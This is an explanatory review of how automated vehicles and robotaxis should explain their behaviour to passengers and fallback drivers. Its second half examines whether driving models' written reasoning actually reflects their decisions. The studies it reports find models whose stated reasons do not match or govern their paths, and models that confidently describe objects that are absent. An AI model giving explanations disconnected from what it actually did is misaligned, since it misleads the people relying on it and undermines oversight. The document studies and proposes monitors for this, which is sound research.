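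Paying riders seem to want this too. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) took 22 robotaxi rides and interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, from once to more than 100 times. The riders complained of over-cautious driving, gaps in the information they got about timing and operation, and not knowing how to respond in an emergency. They wanted feedback that explained the vehicle's behaviour. A message such as "giving way to a cyclist" would explain driving that a passenger might otherwise think too timid. But the interviewees were all between 19 and 29 and had chosen to use robotaxis, so the study doesn't show what older or reluctant passengers want.

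### The recipient and the moment

One event may need different messages for different people. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) gives the example of a Waymo car that stops for pedestrians. A display on its roof shows one sign to the people crossing and another to the drivers behind, who might otherwise try to pass, but neither sign helps the passenger in the back seat.

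Inside the vehicle, the main division is again between fallback users and passengers. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* bases this division on automation level. When a person may have to drive, transparency matters for the handover, while in a vehicle that handles every situation it mostly serves trust and comfort. This is roughly right, but transparency can also affect passengers' safety, because a passenger who doesn't know what is happening may get out at a junction with moving traffic.

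The best direct evidence on timing comes from *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 32 people each took four drives in a driving simulator set up as a Level 4 car. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On the second, it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand ("Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping."), and on the third, it did so within one second afterwards. On the fourth, it explained what it was about to do and then asked for permission.

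Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand, and significantly more than in each of the other drives. When Du and colleagues pooled the before and after conditions and compared them with no explanation, the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the drives. Asking for permission had a small drawback, because participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that only announced its plan. Lionel Robert, a co-author, says in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* that "Explanations in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things".

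The events differed between drives. An oversized vehicle appeared with the early explanation and an abruptly stopped truck with the late one, so part of the effect could come from the truck. However, other experiments that Du and colleagues review also suggest that explaining early works better. The explanation came before the action in those that found more trust or acceptance, and after it in the one that found no gain in trust.

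Seven seconds' notice also isn't always possible. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in that time. Software can detect a dark traffic light from that far away, or learn about it from other vehicles in the fleet, but it can't give seven seconds' notice of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. For sudden events, the car can only explain afterwards or not at all. The lack of a trust benefit isn't a good reason to stay silent, because a late explanation can still improve understanding, which is arguably more valuable than trust. In the late-explanation experiment reviewed by Du and colleagues (Körber and colleagues, 2018), people understood the system and the reasons for its takeover requests better, even though their trust did not rise.

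### What the message contains

Atakishiyev and colleagues write an explanation as a set of four elements:

I = (s, a, f, t)

Here s is the traffic scenario, a is the action, f is the factor that caused the action and t is the time of delivery. At the junction, s is a crossing with dark signals, a is waiting and f is the cyclist. The message "Stopped at junction" gives s and a but omits f. The notation also shows when a message is out of date. If the cyclist passes and the taxi then waits for an answer from remote staff, a stays the same but f changes, so the passenger needs a new message although the taxi hasn't moved.

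In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested messages that leave out either the action or the reason for it. Participants drove a simulator that gave a message before it braked automatically. Messages that described only the action ("The car is braking") led to poor driving. Messages that gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") led to better driving, and drivers liked them best. Messages that gave both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

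The result was probably poor because a driver can already feel the car brake, so "the car is braking" takes up her attention without telling her what to look for. The same should be true for a fallback user who has to take the wheel. It is less true for a passenger, who may want to know beforehand that the taxi is going to stop, though once it has stopped she only needs to be told why.

The reason can be more or less specific. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, an earlier experiment by Omeiza's group found that people understood a vehicle best when it explained why it had not done something else. At the junction, "The cyclist will get there first" does this in six words. ("There isn't a three-second gap" is closer to the planner's rule, but few passengers would know what to make of it.)

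Designers most often leave out what the vehicle will do next, which may be what a waiting passenger cares about most. From the message "Moving off when the cyclist has passed", she knows how the wait will end. An estimate in seconds would be even more useful if the software can keep to it.

Wrong explanations are surprisingly harmful. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant saw nine drives in three versions: one with a correct explanation, one whose explanation gave the right action but the wrong reason (the car braked for a pedestrian but announced a cyclist), and one whose explanation got both wrong. The car drove lawfully and identically in every version.

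| Measure (0 to 10 unless marked) | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row is striking because the driving had not changed. People apparently took a wrong explanation as evidence of how well the car drives. This makes some sense, since a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may well have misclassified the pedestrian. Confidence dropped by roughly another half point when acting on the mistaken description would have caused a crash.

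Two features of the experiment limit what a designer can take from it. Everyone saw the same drive three times, which must have made the errors easy to spot. There was also no version without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. The result still gives designers a practical reason, besides honesty, to base explanations on what the planner used.

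### Length and channel

None of these experiments varied message length while keeping the content the same, so the case for brevity is indirect. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." takes under two seconds. A 33-word rerouting announcement takes about 13 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 180 metres. Long messages suit a route change, because the information stays true for minutes, but not a wait whose cause may change before the message ends. One rider in *When2Talk* thought a short acknowledgement was enough even for important events.

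The evidence on which sense to use is mixed. In one experiment that Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise, Schneider and colleagues compared light, sound, text, vibration and a display of the objects the car had detected. People preferred light or the object display when the car was telling them about something ahead, and sound and light when it was reacting to an event. They disliked text, and found sound disturbing over time. But Deng and He cite work by Gu and colleagues in which detailed text helped robotaxi passengers keep a stable sense of safety during incidents.

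These findings can be reconciled because text and speech suit different situations. Text is a poor way to report a lane change that is over before anyone can read the message. It works well for explaining why a taxi has stopped, because the passenger has time to read the explanation and can look back at it. Speech reaches a passenger who is looking at a phone, but the message is gone once she has heard it. A reasonable default is to use speech for news the passenger might miss and a screen for information that stays true for a while.

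Urgent takeover requests are a separate case. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a simulator study by Faltaous and colleagues in which combining sound, visual signals and vibration worked well for highly urgent requests. This agrees with the combination of signals in UN Regulation 157.

### Unpredictable situations

A car can surprise its occupants while working as designed, for example by pulling over for a siren they haven't heard or leaving the usual route because of traffic several streets away. Du and colleagues used events like these in their experiment, so its result applies directly. The car should announce what it is about to do and why, if the software knows early enough. If the action differs from what human drivers usually do, as when a taxi waits at a junction where they would go, the message should address the action the passenger expected.

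Causes that the occupant cannot see are more troublesome, because she can't check the explanation against the road. Kaufman's participants lost confidence because they could see a pedestrian where the car had announced a cyclist. If the obstacle is behind a van, or the taxi is waiting for remote staff, a wrong explanation passes unnoticed and the passenger may trust the car more on the strength of it. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues, outside driving, in which non-experts tended not to catch faulty explanations and believed the system anyway. The occasions when an explanation is most useful are therefore also those when nobody in the car can catch a mistake. A message about a hidden cause should have a direct link to the factor in the software. (Whether such links can be built is a subject of its own.)

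Near the edge of the operational design domain, the two kinds of occupant need almost opposite things. A fallback user needs to know which limit is coming, where, and what he will face when he takes the wheel, as in "Fog in 2 kilometres, prepare to drive". Stating the limit openly helps. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reports an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when an automated vehicle clearly showed its limitations.

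A passenger needs to know how the limit will affect her trip. "Heavy rain, driving more slowly" is enough if the taxi can keep driving, and "Heavy rain, stopping at the next safe place" is enough if it can't. There is little research on this. The closest test in these experiments was in Du's simulator, where the car reached faded road markings and prompted the passenger with "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" She had less information for making that choice than the software did. A robotaxi has no good reason to offer a passenger such a choice unless it depends on her preferences, such as whether to take a longer route or use a different drop-off point.

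### Messages when the software is unsure

Suppose the taxi's cameras pick up a low, dark shape in the junction. The perception software estimates a 40% chance that it is a bin bag, 35% that it is a dog and 25% that it is something else, so the planner makes the taxi wait. On these figures, telling passengers it is a bin bag would be wrong more often than right, and telling them "bin bag, 40%" would be accurate but confusing.

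Research on showing uncertainty treats drivers and passengers differently. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2013 in which drivers who were told how uncertain the system was trusted and accepted it more, were more aware of the situation and knew more about the system's limits. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, left uncertainty out of their design for disabled passengers because these passengers cannot take over and are not allowed to. The same argument applies to anyone in the back of a driverless taxi, who can only worry about the uncertainty, whereas a driver can respond by watching more closely.

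When the software can't identify an object, it can give passengers a more general description that it is sure of, which is better than a confident guess: "Something is in the road ahead. Waiting until it is clear." This message is true whether the object is a bag or a dog, shows that the software hasn't identified it, and tells passengers what will happen next. If the software can't even tell whether there is an object (because of low sun, say), it can still truthfully say, "The view ahead is unclear. Waiting." The vaguer wording is preferable because confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist lowered comfort by more than a point in Kaufman's results. None of these studies tested such wording on passengers, however, and "something" might frighten people more than it reassures them.

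The vehicle should tell a fallback user what it is unsure about and where, with a message such as "Object ahead not recognised, left lane". It can send remote staff the image, the candidate labels and the percentages, because their job is to resolve the uncertainty.

### Blind and low-vision passengers

Robotaxis could matter most to people who cannot see well enough to drive, but many of them can make little or no use of a touchscreen in the back seat. They also can't see why the taxi has stopped, so it needs to explain stops that a sighted passenger would understand, such as one for a pedestrian on a crossing.

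In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people, seven of them totally blind, on rides in a people carrier. They rode in small groups with a human driver who stood in for the automation and did not speak to them. The rides lasted about 50 minutes on real roads, with real braking and traffic noise, which a screen-based simulator can't reproduce.

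The participants mostly preferred voice. They wanted to hear street names, turns and progress, and to be able to ask what had happened after a sudden stop. One recalled how much it had helped when a companion explained that another car had pulled out. They did not want a running commentary. Several found it stressful to hear about things they couldn't act on, and one man felt almost mocked for being unable to see a bicycle when a car announced it at six o'clock. Vibration and other touch signals appealed less than the researchers had expected, because people often couldn't tell what a signal meant or what to do about it.

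Many people in this group already rely on drivers they can't see, so trusting a driverless car felt like a smaller step to them than it might to a sighted person. But with no driver to blame, an unexplained manoeuvre may lower their trust in driverless cars in general. An explanation after hard braking is therefore more valuable to them than would be expected from the trust ratings in Du's experiment.

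Colley and colleagues compared three amounts of spoken information in an online study of 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, who watched and listened to three six-minute rides. One ride had only safety-related signals, the next added manoeuvres and route updates, and the fullest also described sights and the surroundings at the destination. Trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with the safety signals alone to 3.97 with the middle version, and was about the same, 3.94, with the fullest. Visually impaired participants rated the practical quality of the fullest version lower than that of the middle one. The group was small and varied, though, and one blind participant asked for a lot more information, including the current speed and how much of the trip was complete.

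The dashboard used large icons and high contrast, and one of the researchers, who has a visual disability, had checked it. Visually impaired participants still rated it lower than sighted participants did (3.58 against 4.30 out of 5). Good screen design is useful for people with some sight, but it can't replace speech.

The default specification therefore needs to change for a blind passenger. The taxi should explain hard braking and unexpected stops aloud without being asked, and answer other questions when she asks by voice or presses a button she can find by touch. It should always announce whether a stop is the destination, because she could mistake the stop at the dark junction for the end of the trip and open the door into traffic. At the real destination, she needs to know which side to get out on and what is beside the car. Ma's participants said they felt most exposed when boarding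 and getting out, and one worried about a pole blocking the door. Every spoken message also needs a text version for deaf passengers.

Systems that answer passengers' open-ended questions can fail when a question contains a false assumption. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, about five driving scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly, but it failed on questions such as why a car was turning left when it was turning right. Sighted passengers would seldom make that mistake, but a passenger who can't see the road and has to infer the turn from the car's movement easily could, and would most need the system to correct it.

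### The case against explaining more

Explanations take attention, and people get tired of them. Drivers in Koo's study drove most safely with the fullest messages but felt worse for it. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues, conducted on real roads with a researcher playing the part of the automation, in which people preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous stream. *When2Talk* found that people felt much less interrupted when the car spoke less. A sighted participant in Colley's study pointed out that if a car normally makes a sound when it detects a pedestrian, passengers will come to expect it and worry whenever they see a pedestrian and hear nothing.

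These studies are good evidence against constant narration but weak evidence against explaining at all. They also found that people wanted messages about consequential events and thought worse of a car that told them almost nothing.

The more serious objection is that a fluent explanation could win trust that the driving hasn't earned. Shen and colleagues found that 78% of their participants had little trust in automated vehicles, but 72% rated the reliability of the explanations such vehicles would give above five out of ten. This suggests that people can believe a vehicle's explanations even when they distrust the vehicle. Kaufman found that wrong explanations alone lowered people's confidence in the driving, so well-chosen ones can presumably raise it.

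How much this extra trust matters depends on what the person might do with it. A fallback user who trusts the system too much may stop paying attention. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* links high trust to reduced attention, and inactivity to poorer takeovers. A stream of reassuring messages is hazardous for this user, and explanations of limits and failures deserve priority. A passenger doesn't have to monitor the system, but if she trusts it too much, she may stay in a taxi she should leave or book one in weather it can't handle. These studies didn't measure either behavior.

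### Effects on trust and effects on safety

Almost all of this evidence concerns attitudes. Kaufman, Shen, Colley and their co-workers used ratings of videos. Du's participants sat in a simulated car that never asked them to take over, and the riders in *When2Talk* could not drive at all. Of these experiments, only Koo and colleagues' measured how safely people drove, and the messages that led to the safest driving were not the ones that drivers liked best.

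Some direct evidence suggests that giving a fallback user a reason improves their driving, but it comes from one simulator and a braking system rather than a full handover. There is no direct evidence here that explanations make passengers safer. "Please stay seated" may plausibly keep people in their seats at a live junction, but testing this would mean counting how many undo their belts or reach for the door with and without the message. Trust scores cited in a specification are not evidence of safe behaviour, because they don't measure what passengers do.

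An explanation works well if people trust the car more when it is driving well and less when it is not, so higher trust alone is not a success. An experiment can test this only if it varies the quality of the driving as well as the explanation, and Kaufman's deliberately kept the driving constant.

### A decision table for the dark junction

The table applies these choices to the taxi. The messages about remote staff and unidentified objects are inferred from related results, so they are the ones to test first. The fallback user's row assumes a privately owned Level 3 car at the same junction. The table leaves out messages for a taxi that cannot continue or is under attack, because those involve further duties.

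| What is happening | When to explain | Message | Channel | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi approaches the dark lights | About seven seconds before it brakes | "Traffic lights are out. Stopping at the line." | Speech and screen | Trust gain from early explanations in Du and colleagues |
| Taxi waits for the cyclist; sighted passenger is watching the road | As it stops | "Giving way to a cyclist" | Screen, with speech on request | Silence about visible events did no clear harm in Hamid and colleagues |
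| Same wait; passenger is blind or looking at a phone | As it stops | "Not your stop yet. Giving way to a cyclist." | Speech and screen | Needs described by Ma and colleagues; inference for phone users |
| Taxi brakes hard for the cyclist | Straight afterwards | "Braked for a cyclist. Please stay seated." | Speech and screen | Near-crashes in Shen and colleagues; sudden stops in Ma and colleagues |
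| Taxi waits for an answer from remote staff | As soon as this becomes the reason, then whenever it changes | "Waiting for a reply from support staff. Please stay seated." | Speech and screen | Hidden cause; inference |
| Software cannot identify an object in the junction | As the taxi stops | "Something is in the road ahead. Waiting until it is clear." | Speech and screen | Cost of wrong reasons in Kaufman and colleagues; wording untested |
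| Level 3 car needs its fallback user | Early enough for a full handover | "Take over. Lights out, cyclist on the right." | Sound, vibration and display | Reasons improved driving in Koo and colleagues |
| Cyclist approaches and cannot tell whether the taxi will move | While the taxi waits | A sign that the taxi is giving way | Outside display | Waymo's roof display, as described by Atakishiyev and colleagues |

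## Producing an explanation that matches the decision

A taxi waiting at a junction could tell its passenger "Giving way to a cyclist" or "Traffic lights are out". Both messages can be true of the same scene, but only one of them may be the reason the taxi is waiting. A wrong reason can mislead the passenger or lower her confidence in the car, so whoever writes the messages needs a way to find the factor that decided the car's behaviour. How well they can do that depends mostly on the kind of software that drives the car.

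### Reading the reason from the planner

The easiest case is a planner that gives each possible action a penalty for every consideration and picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose the taxi's planner compares two actions at the junction.

| Source of cost | Go on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | 3 |
| Dead lights | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

(A stopped taxi is still somewhat at risk in the dark, which is why stopping also has a cost for the lights and the cyclist.)

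Stopping has the lower total, so the taxi stops. To find out why, an engineer can remove one factor, recalculate the totals and see whether the decision changes. Without the cyclist, the total is 2 for going on and 4 for stopping, so the taxi goes on. With the cyclist there and the lights working, the total is 6 for going on and 4 for stopping, so the taxi still stops. The explanation "I stopped because the lights are out" is therefore false, but a passenger who can see that the lights are out would have no reason to doubt it.

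Subtracting one column from the other gives the same answer faster. The cyclist adds 5 points in favour of stopping, the dead lights add 1, and the delay subtracts 3, so stopping won by 3 points. Removing a factor reverses the decision only if that factor added more than 3 points, and the cyclist is the only one that did.

A planner made of explicit rules is even easier to explain, because the software can record which rule applied and the values that triggered it, such as a gap of one second where the rule requires three. With either kind of planner, the explanation can correctly identify a factor without which the vehicle would have acted differently, but it can't guarantee that the vehicle perceived that factor correctly. If the perception software mistook a signpost for a cyclist, "Giving way to a cyclist" would match the decision even though no cyclist was there.

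### Limits of the removal test

If a pedestrian also steps out and adds the same costs as the cyclist, going on costs 14 and stopping costs 6. The taxi still stops if the software removes only the cyclist (8 against 5) or only the pedestrian. By this test, neither of them mattered, although the taxi would go on if both were gone. When either of two causes is sufficient alone, the software has to remove factors in groups, and the number of groups grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten factors. Testing only single factors and then pairs takes 55 runs and would catch this case.

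Two factors can also both be necessary for a decision. If the cyclist is further away, so that she adds 3.5 to the total for going on instead of 6, the totals are 5.5 for going on and 5 for stopping. The taxi still stops, but it would go on if the cyclist were absent (2 against 4) or if the lights worked (3.5 against 4). "Because the lights are out" is now only half of the explanation, although only the cyclist's distance has changed. A designer therefore can't write one fixed reason for "dark junction with cyclist", so the software has to work out the reason for each decision.

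What replaces the factor also matters. Working lights could be green or red, and the taxi would stop for red whoever was coming. The calculation removes the cost of the dead lights, as if the lights were working and green.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is a test set for driving models built on a formal version of this idea. An object is an "active" cause if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Anything else is a "distractor". Under these definitions, the cyclist is an active cause of the taxi's stop but the dead lights are not.

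To label real street scenes this way, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, propose causes for people to check. The reviewers corrected 46% of 3,189 scenes. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor. The reviewers also relied on judgement, since nobody can replay a real scene with an object removed. A capable model labelling a scene from outside the driving system apparently identifies too many causes, which is a risk for anyone who plans to use such a model to explain that system's decisions.

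Causal methods such as CEMA, which Gyevnar and colleagues presented in 2024, vary the scene instead of deleting one item. CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many versions of what the other road users might have done, and checks which of their actions correlate with the car's decision. This works better than deletion when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the cyclist turns off in half the simulated runs, and the pedestrian independently turns back in half. The taxi stops in every run where the cyclist keeps coming but in only half of the runs where she doesn't, so the method identifies her as a cause of the stop. It identifies the pedestrian as a cause for the same reason. However, the explanation's accuracy depends on the simulation's, and the method needs a planner that engineers can rerun many times.

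### Heat maps and captions

An end-to-end model has no table of costs to read, so researchers have often used images that show what influenced the network. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish saliency maps, which engineers compute after the fact, from attention maps, which a built-in part of the network produces. Engineers can make a saliency map by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering one patch of the image at a time and rerunning the network to see how the output changes. An attention map shows how much weight the network gave to each region when it combined them.

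A saliency map is evidence that certain pixels influenced the output. It doesn't show what the network identified them as, or whether they favoured stopping or continuing. At the dark junction, a good map might well correctly highlight both the cyclist and the traffic lights, because the lights do add to the costs. A passenger would probably conclude from it that the taxi had stopped for the lights. Attention maps are weaker evidence, because later layers can discard what an earlier layer attended to. Both kinds of map are useful to a developer checking whether the network was responding to the road or to a reflection on the bonnet.

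Captions can explain a car's actions in plain words, but the explanation may not match the decision. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues published the best-known early caption dataset, BDD-X, in 2018. People watched driving videos and wrote down what the car did and why, and a network learned to write similar sentences about new footage. The researchers also tied the caption network to the image regions that the driving network attended to. But the people who wrote the reasons had not been driving, so the network learned what sounds convincing to an onlooker. Chembu and colleagues therefore place BDD-X at the lowest level of their causal scale, which only requires a model to capture what usually occurs together. Cars at junctions usually stop because of the lights, so a caption model could easily give that reason for the taxi's stop.

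### Models that write out their reasoning

The driving models of 2025 and 2026 appear to do away with the onlooker. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text and a path for the car, and in many designs the text comes first. Researchers have tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo more than any other such model. Version 1.5 came out in March 2026, and a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed in August, after most of the testing described here had begun.

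*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo works. One network takes in the images, the car's recent motion and a written prompt. It then writes, word by word, a "Chain-of-Causation", a short statement that links a decision to its causes, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. Each of its layers can use what the first network stored about the images, the motion, the prompt and the statement.

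The action expert can therefore follow the images and ignore the sentence. Basic training does nothing to prevent this. The first network learns to reproduce reference sentences. The action expert learns from mixtures of random noise ε and the correct action a,

z = (1 − t)ε + ta,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct action), and it has to predict the difference a − ε that leads from one to the other. Neither exercise compares the sentence with the path. Developers add that comparison later, if at all. NVIDIA's own paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes a further training stage meant to strengthen the reasoning and align the model's outputs.

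Other models connect text and path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues with a series of movement codes. ORION condenses its reasoning into a single internal signal for the planner. In OmniDrive, the path doesn't depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that when text and path share only their visual input, the text may explain the action after the fact.

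### Changing the text

The direct way to test whether the text governs the path is to change only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reasoning, had another model rewrite its decision to mean something different ("nudge right" for "nudge left"), or negated it. Any new wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras to provide a comparison for the size of these effects. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres.

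| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

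AutoVLA responds more when its text is removed than when the text is replaced with one that has the opposite meaning. ORION's path barely changes when the decision is reversed. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to meaning, but its largest shift is only 19.46% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, which is a little harsh for Alpamayo 1.5. The effect of blinding a car is a very demanding standard for comparison, and the rewritten decisions moved the end of the car's path by 2.09 metres on average, which could easily determine whether it stops before a line or on it. The near-zero effect of deleting the sentence is not strong evidence of weak coupling either. If the sentence merely repeats what the images show, then either is sufficient alone and removing one changes nothing, as in the example of the cyclist and the pedestrian. But this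 also means that a sentence that agrees with the images may contribute nothing to the decision.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split by running the models in a simulator and replacing their reasoning at each step. For ORION, they took text the model had written before braking and inserted it on an empty road. The car planned to travel a shorter distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps, 0.429 metres). Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the planned distance by nearly twice as much (0.846 metres), which suggests that ORION's text influences the car, but not through its meaning.

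A text about a pedestrian or a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 slow down, and a text about accelerating made it speed up slightly. When the researchers kept the text about a car in place during a drive, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The older Alpamayo-R1 reacted only a fifth to a third as strongly in the step-by-step tests. Nguyen and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because Alpamayo had never trained on the simulator's images and probably relied on the text more than it would on a real street.

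By contrast, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory rationales for a single scene, and its path stayed the same every time. This shows that the text can fail to change the path, but one scene can't show how often that happens. Together, the three studies suggest that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text has some effect on its path, that the effect varies a lot from scene to scene, and that ORION's text shouldn't count as an explanation.

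### Changing the scene

The earlier example removed the cyclist from the planner's calculations. With an end-to-end model, researchers have to remove her from the camera images instead. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as reasons, along with their shadows and reflections, and ran the models again. In every case they evaluated, the new text no longer mentioned the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new text. After one edit, Alpamayo 1.5 replaced "nudge right" with "nudge left" but steered almost exactly as before.

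Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, took the opposite approach and added AI-generated hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. A model succeeded if it recognised the hazard in its text and chose its path in response to that hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded in 4.6% of cases, and a model that the researchers had trained specifically for faithful reasoning succeeded in 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes it comes to about five successes against three, which is hardly evidence that the training helped. The low success rates are more informative, although the models had not seen AI-generated images in training and might do better with real hazards.

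Similar scenes should also get similar explanations. According to Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input and found that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning text changed as when it didn't. The text and path evidently tend to change together. The text may steer the path, or the disturbed images may affect both.

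### Comparing the text with the path

Researchers can check whether a car's actions match the text it produced beforehand by recording and comparing the two, without any editing. Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The Alpamayo figures may be too pessimistic, because the researchers judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of the car, and they describe no correction for bends. In one case from Yu and colleagues, the text described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it. Once Yu and colleagues allowed for the lane, the results improved, but of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 explanations that fitted the scene, 26 still did not match the path.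 That is far too many for a message that a passenger is supposed to rely on.

A model's explanation can match the vehicle's path without reflecting how the model chose it. Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision, and they treat consistency between text and path as necessary but not sufficient for the second kind. ORION's stated intention matched its action in 74% to 100% of cases across the simulator scenarios, usually more often than Alpamayo's, but shuffled words slowed it down just as well as ordered ones. An assessor who compared only text with behaviour would have wrongly judged ORION the more faithful model.

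### Asking misleading questions

A model that can identify why it acted should reject false reasons. The taxi's passenger might ask, "Would you have gone if the lights were working?", and the right answer is no. *CausalDriveBench* contains 7,285 questions, many of this type. In some, the model must say whether the car would have behaved differently without a clearly visible but irrelevant object, and in others it must identify the irrelevant objects.

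The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of all questions correctly, where guessing would score 45.8%. Four models scored below chance. The models averaged 52.0% on the questions about irrelevant objects. The driving models tended to give visible but irrelevant objects a causal role, while most of the general-purpose models made the opposite mistake. How well a model answered had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well it predicted the car's path.

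Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 36.9%, almost 34 points below the general model it was built on. The answer format may explain some of the gap, because the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong, and Alpamayo was trained to write one kind of sentence rather than to answer quiz questions. The result still matters for developers who want to let passengers ask follow-up questions, and it fits with LLaVA's failure on questions that assumed the wrong turn.

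### Confident accounts of misperceived scenes

An explanation can also fail because the model has misread the road. Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations against the scene and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of those, a stated fact was wrong or had no support in the images. In one, Alpamayo kept its distance from a vehicle that it described, without expressing any doubt, as "directly ahead in our lane" when the vehicle was in the next lane.

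Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another car, 16 of 42 lane changes, and only 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are relevant here because the taxi at the junction is yielding. The researchers chose scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so the overall error rate on ordinary trips could be quite different.

An explanation can faithfully reflect a car's decision even when the car has misperceived the road, as one episode in Nguyen's simulator shows. On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time, so the false text was holding the car back. The text was a faithful explanation and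 would be useful to an engineer, but "Waiting for an animal to cross" would have misled a passenger about the road.

A factor cited in a message to a passenger must have made a difference to the decision and must actually be present. Text from a driving model can't establish its own accuracy, because it comes from the same network that may have misread the images. If the text mentions a cyclist, an independent source, such as a radar or lidar track in the right place, is much better evidence that the cyclist is there.

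### Delay and computing cost

A planner that adds up costs can produce an explanation with very little extra computation, because it already has the numbers and removing a factor takes only one more sum. Simulation methods need more computation, since every imagined version of the scene requires another run of the planner. Testing an end-to-end model by erasing objects isn't feasible on the road and should be done during development. With Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu's team needed 1,332 edited regions for 157 objects, between eight and nine per object, and people reviewed the masks by hand.

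If the car has to write its explanation before it can plan a path, the writing delays its response. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, which is one reason some models write only one sentence. But such a short explanation may leave out contributing causes, as in the case where the cyclist and the lights were both necessary.

Checking the text also takes time, and Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare each sentence with the planned path. A simple rule-based monitor took 2.1 milliseconds but caught only 9 of 26 mismatches. Their most accurate version used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and caught 21, with 4 false alarms among 74 matching pairs. They ran it in batches and could not time it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also caught 21, with 7 false alarms, but took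 3.75 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 52 metres. A model that picks an answer without writing anything took 0.102 seconds and caught 23, but raised 22 false alarms.

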